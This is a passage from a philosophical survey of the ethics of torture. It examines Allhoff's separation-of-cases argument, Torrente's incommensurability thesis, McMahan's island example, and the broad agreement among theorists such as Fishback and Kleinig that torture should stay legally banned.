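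Allhoff finds virtue ethics hard to apply. Torturing someone is unfriendly, he says, but so is letting many people die, and philosophers have defined justice in too many ways for it to decide the matter. He therefore asks us to imagine the best possible person in the interrogator's place, and to suppose that fairly minor torture would be enough. He accepts that this person would show some vice by torturing the captive, but he calls the case a tragic dilemma, in which she will act viciously whatever she does. He thinks a single act of torture is less vicious than allowing many deaths, and he sees no plausible way to deny that she would torture.

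An absolutist would deny that refusing is vicious. In Anscombe's view, people are not responsible for the bad consequences of refusing to do wrong, so the interrogator who refuses faces a terrible choice but can still act well. Allhoff's supposition that the torture is minor does not help much either, because milder treatment is easier to accept but less clearly torture.

He treats particularism very briefly. He argues that particularists have no principles, so their theory cannot rule out torture in every possible case. He concludes that torture must be permissible in some possible case, and that he can add whatever details that case needs.

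A theory can lack a rule against torture without implying that torture is sometimes right. A particularist could conclude in every version of the story that the interrogator should refuse. Separating the cases also requires every theory to permit torture in the same case. If a utilitarian permits it in one case and a particularist only in another, we have to know which of them is right before we can judge either case.

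There is a more serious problem if one of the plausible theories is a virtue ethics with an absolute ban. The argument from intention leads to such a theory, because it makes aiming at a helpless captive's agony vicious however many lives it saves. Call this theory A, and let T stand for all the theories that permit torture in the ticking-bomb case. Allhoff can then say only this:

1. T or A is true.
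2. If T is true, then R is true.
3. If A is true, then R is false.
4. So either R is true or A is true.

In other words, either torture is permissible in the ticking-bomb case or the absolutists are right, which everyone knew before the argument began.

### Ruling out the theories that disagree

Allhoff sees this problem in Kant's ethics, which he thinks clearly forbids torture. He therefore tries to eliminate it with a separate argument, which he says applies equally to any view with the same implication:

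1. If Kant's theory is true, torture is impermissible in the ticking-bomb case.
2. Torture is permissible in the ticking-bomb case.
3. So Kant's theory is false.

The argument is valid, but its second premise is what he set out to prove. Anyone who accepts it already accepts his conclusion and does not need separation of cases. An absolutist will reject it, and his survey of the other theories gives her no reason to change her mind.

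Allhoff's first defence of the premise is that it is self-evident, and he suggests that a critic who denies this is "intellectually disingenuous". But he also argues that no general moral principle can be self-evident, because philosophers disagree about all of them. By that standard, his judgement about the ticking bomb is not self-evident either, because Foot and the Frieds rejected torture in all circumstances. Nothing suggests that they were insincere.

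Allhoff's other defence uses John Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium, in which people compare their principles with their judgements about cases and revise whichever they trust less. Allhoff is more certain that the police may torture the bomber than he is of any moral theory, so he gives up the theory when the two conflict.

That is a reasonable way to decide what to believe. People who are certain that slavery is wrong are right to reject a theory that permits it, even if they cannot find the mistake in the theory. But an absolutist can use the same method and reach the opposite conclusion, if she is surest that nobody should deliberately cause a helpless person agony. She may also be certain that the police must not torture the bomber's small daughter, and suspect that anyone who allows torture to save enough people will eventually have to allow that too.

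So Allhoff begs the question only if he is trying to convince absolutists. He usefully shows people who already share his judgement which theories they have to give up.

### Are they answering the same question?

Torrente thinks the problem goes deeper than a clash of intuitions. He compares the question of whether torture is permissible to the Hydra, the mythical monster that grew two heads whenever Heracles cut one off, because every answer raises further questions about definitions, facts and moral method.

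Torrente concludes that the existing accounts of torture are incommensurable, meaning there is no common standard for comparing them. He borrows the term from Thomas Kuhn, who used it about scientists working with different basic theories. Torrente thinks the problem is worse in the debate about torture, because even two utilitarians may begin from quite different assumptions. He also complains that Gordon's virtue ethics brings order to the debate only for people who adopt it.

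Drawing on the French philosopher Bruno Latour, he tries to describe interrogations in terms of bodies, space, information and security, which people can discuss whatever their moral theory. He does not propose a better moral theory, but hopes that a political community can make ethical decisions in this way without first agreeing on an ethics.

Torrente is right that definitions cause some of the disagreement. McMahan argues, for example, that an absolute ban on torture can make no exception for consent, and would therefore condemn the people who waterboarded Christopher Hitchens, a journalist who had asked them to do it so that he could write about it. But a ban on making helpless people suffer against their will needs no such exception, because it doesn't apply to someone who consented, as Hitchens did. McMahan and an absolutist who defends that narrower ban are talking about different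 rules.

However, another of McMahan's examples shows that the two sides can argue about the same thing. An agent of a cruel regime is torturing a captured rebel on a small island, using a device that causes agony from a distance without injuring the body. The rebel's friends are on the shore a hundred yards away, with rifles and a similar device, but they need an hour to get a boat. They can do nothing, shoot the agent dead, or use their device to disable him with pain until they reach the island.

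Most absolutists about torture accept that the friends would be permitted to kill the agent if there were no other way to stop him. McMahan starts from this premise. Since an hour of agony would harm the agent less than death, he concludes that the friends may use the device, and in fact must.

An absolutist can understand this argument and feel its force without adopting McMahan's theory. She can reply, as Kramer might, that the friends only disable the agent, whereas an interrogator uses pain to make a captive act against his will. McMahan answers that it would be odd for one of these to be absolutely forbidden and the other not. She could also point out that the agent is not a captive when the friends begin, and that he can no longer attack anyone while the pain lasts. She and McMahan now both recognize that they disagree about why helplessness matters.

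The Frieds' changes of mind also give a reason to doubt that the accounts are incommensurable. Charles Fried came to accept an absolute prohibition, and his son Gregory later gave it up for threshold absolutism in his review of Steinhoff. Neither could have learned much from his opponents if they had been answering a different question.

Most of the rivals also agree that the captive's pain counts against torturing him, that the interrogator must not cause more of it than she needs to, and that she may have the wrong man. They disagree about whether a bomber who stays silent is still attacking his victims, whether a vicious act can ever be someone's duty, and how much the number of lives at stake matters. These disagreements may last, but the rivals can identify them and so argue about the same questions.

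### Agreement in practice

Many people who disagree about the ticking-bomb case still reject the same policies. Fishback, a former US Army officer, thinks torture could be justified in principle but never in practice. He suggests that anyone who rejects it absolutely in principle should probably be a pacifist, because war does terrible harm to innocent civilians. Catholic moralists can answer that a soldier need not intend that harm, whereas a torturer has to intend the captive's pain.

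Fishback thinks the debate has focused on the wrong sort of case. In his view, the best argument for torture is that it might help an army destroy a secret network. He heard this argument during special forces training in 2004, when a senior officer showed him and other junior officers *The Battle of Algiers*, a film about the French campaign against Algerian insurgents. The insurgents worked in small cells, and each member knew only his immediate leader, who would hide as soon as he heard of an arrest. Friendly questioning would therefore take too long, but an interrogator who got the leader's name quickly enough could catch him, make him name his own superior and so work up the chain of command.

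Fishback replies that the French tortured hundreds or thousands of innocent Algerians, lost the support of the population and lost the war. Insurgents have also learned from Algeria, and now train their members to hold out until their information is useless. His reply depends on historical claims, so new evidence could weaken it, but the two sides can at least agree on what sort of evidence would count.

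Fishback also argues that combat puts soldiers under so much stress that they may torture prisoners without being ordered to, so they need clear orders not to. If their commanders allow an exception for ticking bombs, frightened soldiers will persuade themselves that they are facing one. He therefore wants armies to ban torture and lesser cruelty without exception, and to keep front-line soldiers from considering the ticking-bomb case when they decide what to do.

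Kleinig reaches a similar position without deciding the ideal case. In his version, an evil scientist called Dr Doom has hidden a nuclear bomb that will destroy Melbourne within an hour. Kleinig suspects that most of us would be relieved if somebody tortured the information out of Doom. But he thinks a person who still rejected torture would not be unreasonable, because our intuitions become less certain as examples become more fantastic. He also thinks torture is a special kind of wrong because it turns a person's own body, loves or beliefs against them.

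Kleinig argues that even if an emergency justified torturing Dr Doom, it would not justify the state in giving a general permission to torture. Once officials have accepted torture to save three million people, they will ask about saving a hundred thousand, then ten, and then about a bomb that is only probably there.

Dershowitz hopes that judges could prevent this by issuing warrants. Kleinig doubts it, because the American court that approves secret surveillance rarely refuses a request. Its judges approved all 1,228 applications in 2002, two of them only after an appeal, and 1,724 of 1,727 in 2003. Kleinig admits that the government might be bringing only strong cases. But the files are secret, so outsiders cannot check, and he suspects that officials who expect a refusal do not apply.

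Several philosophers who would permit torture in an ideal case also oppose making it official. McMahan wants the law to ban it absolutely, because preventing the torture of innocent people matters far more than legally protecting a justified torturer who may never appear. In *Torture in Principle and in Practice*, he says he knows of no real case in which enough was at stake to justify torturing an innocent person. Steinhoff rejects torture warrants even though he defends Dirty Harry's use of torture, and Letwin supports the European ban on utilitarian grounds. Casebeer, who would allow strictly supervised exceptions, expects hardly any real case to qualify. Allhoff, by contrast, says he does not know whether torture does more good than harm in the real world, but he suspects that it is sometimes justified.

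This agreement is mostly about laws and policies, so an individual official may still wonder whether to break the law. McMahan thinks philosophers owe such a person some guidance, because a real emergency might one day make torture permissible. But he is inclined to deny the torturer a legal defence of necessity and to offer at most an excuse or a lighter sentence. Kleinig would also let a court show sympathy in the sentence but not in the verdict, much as the Frankfurt court did with Daschner.
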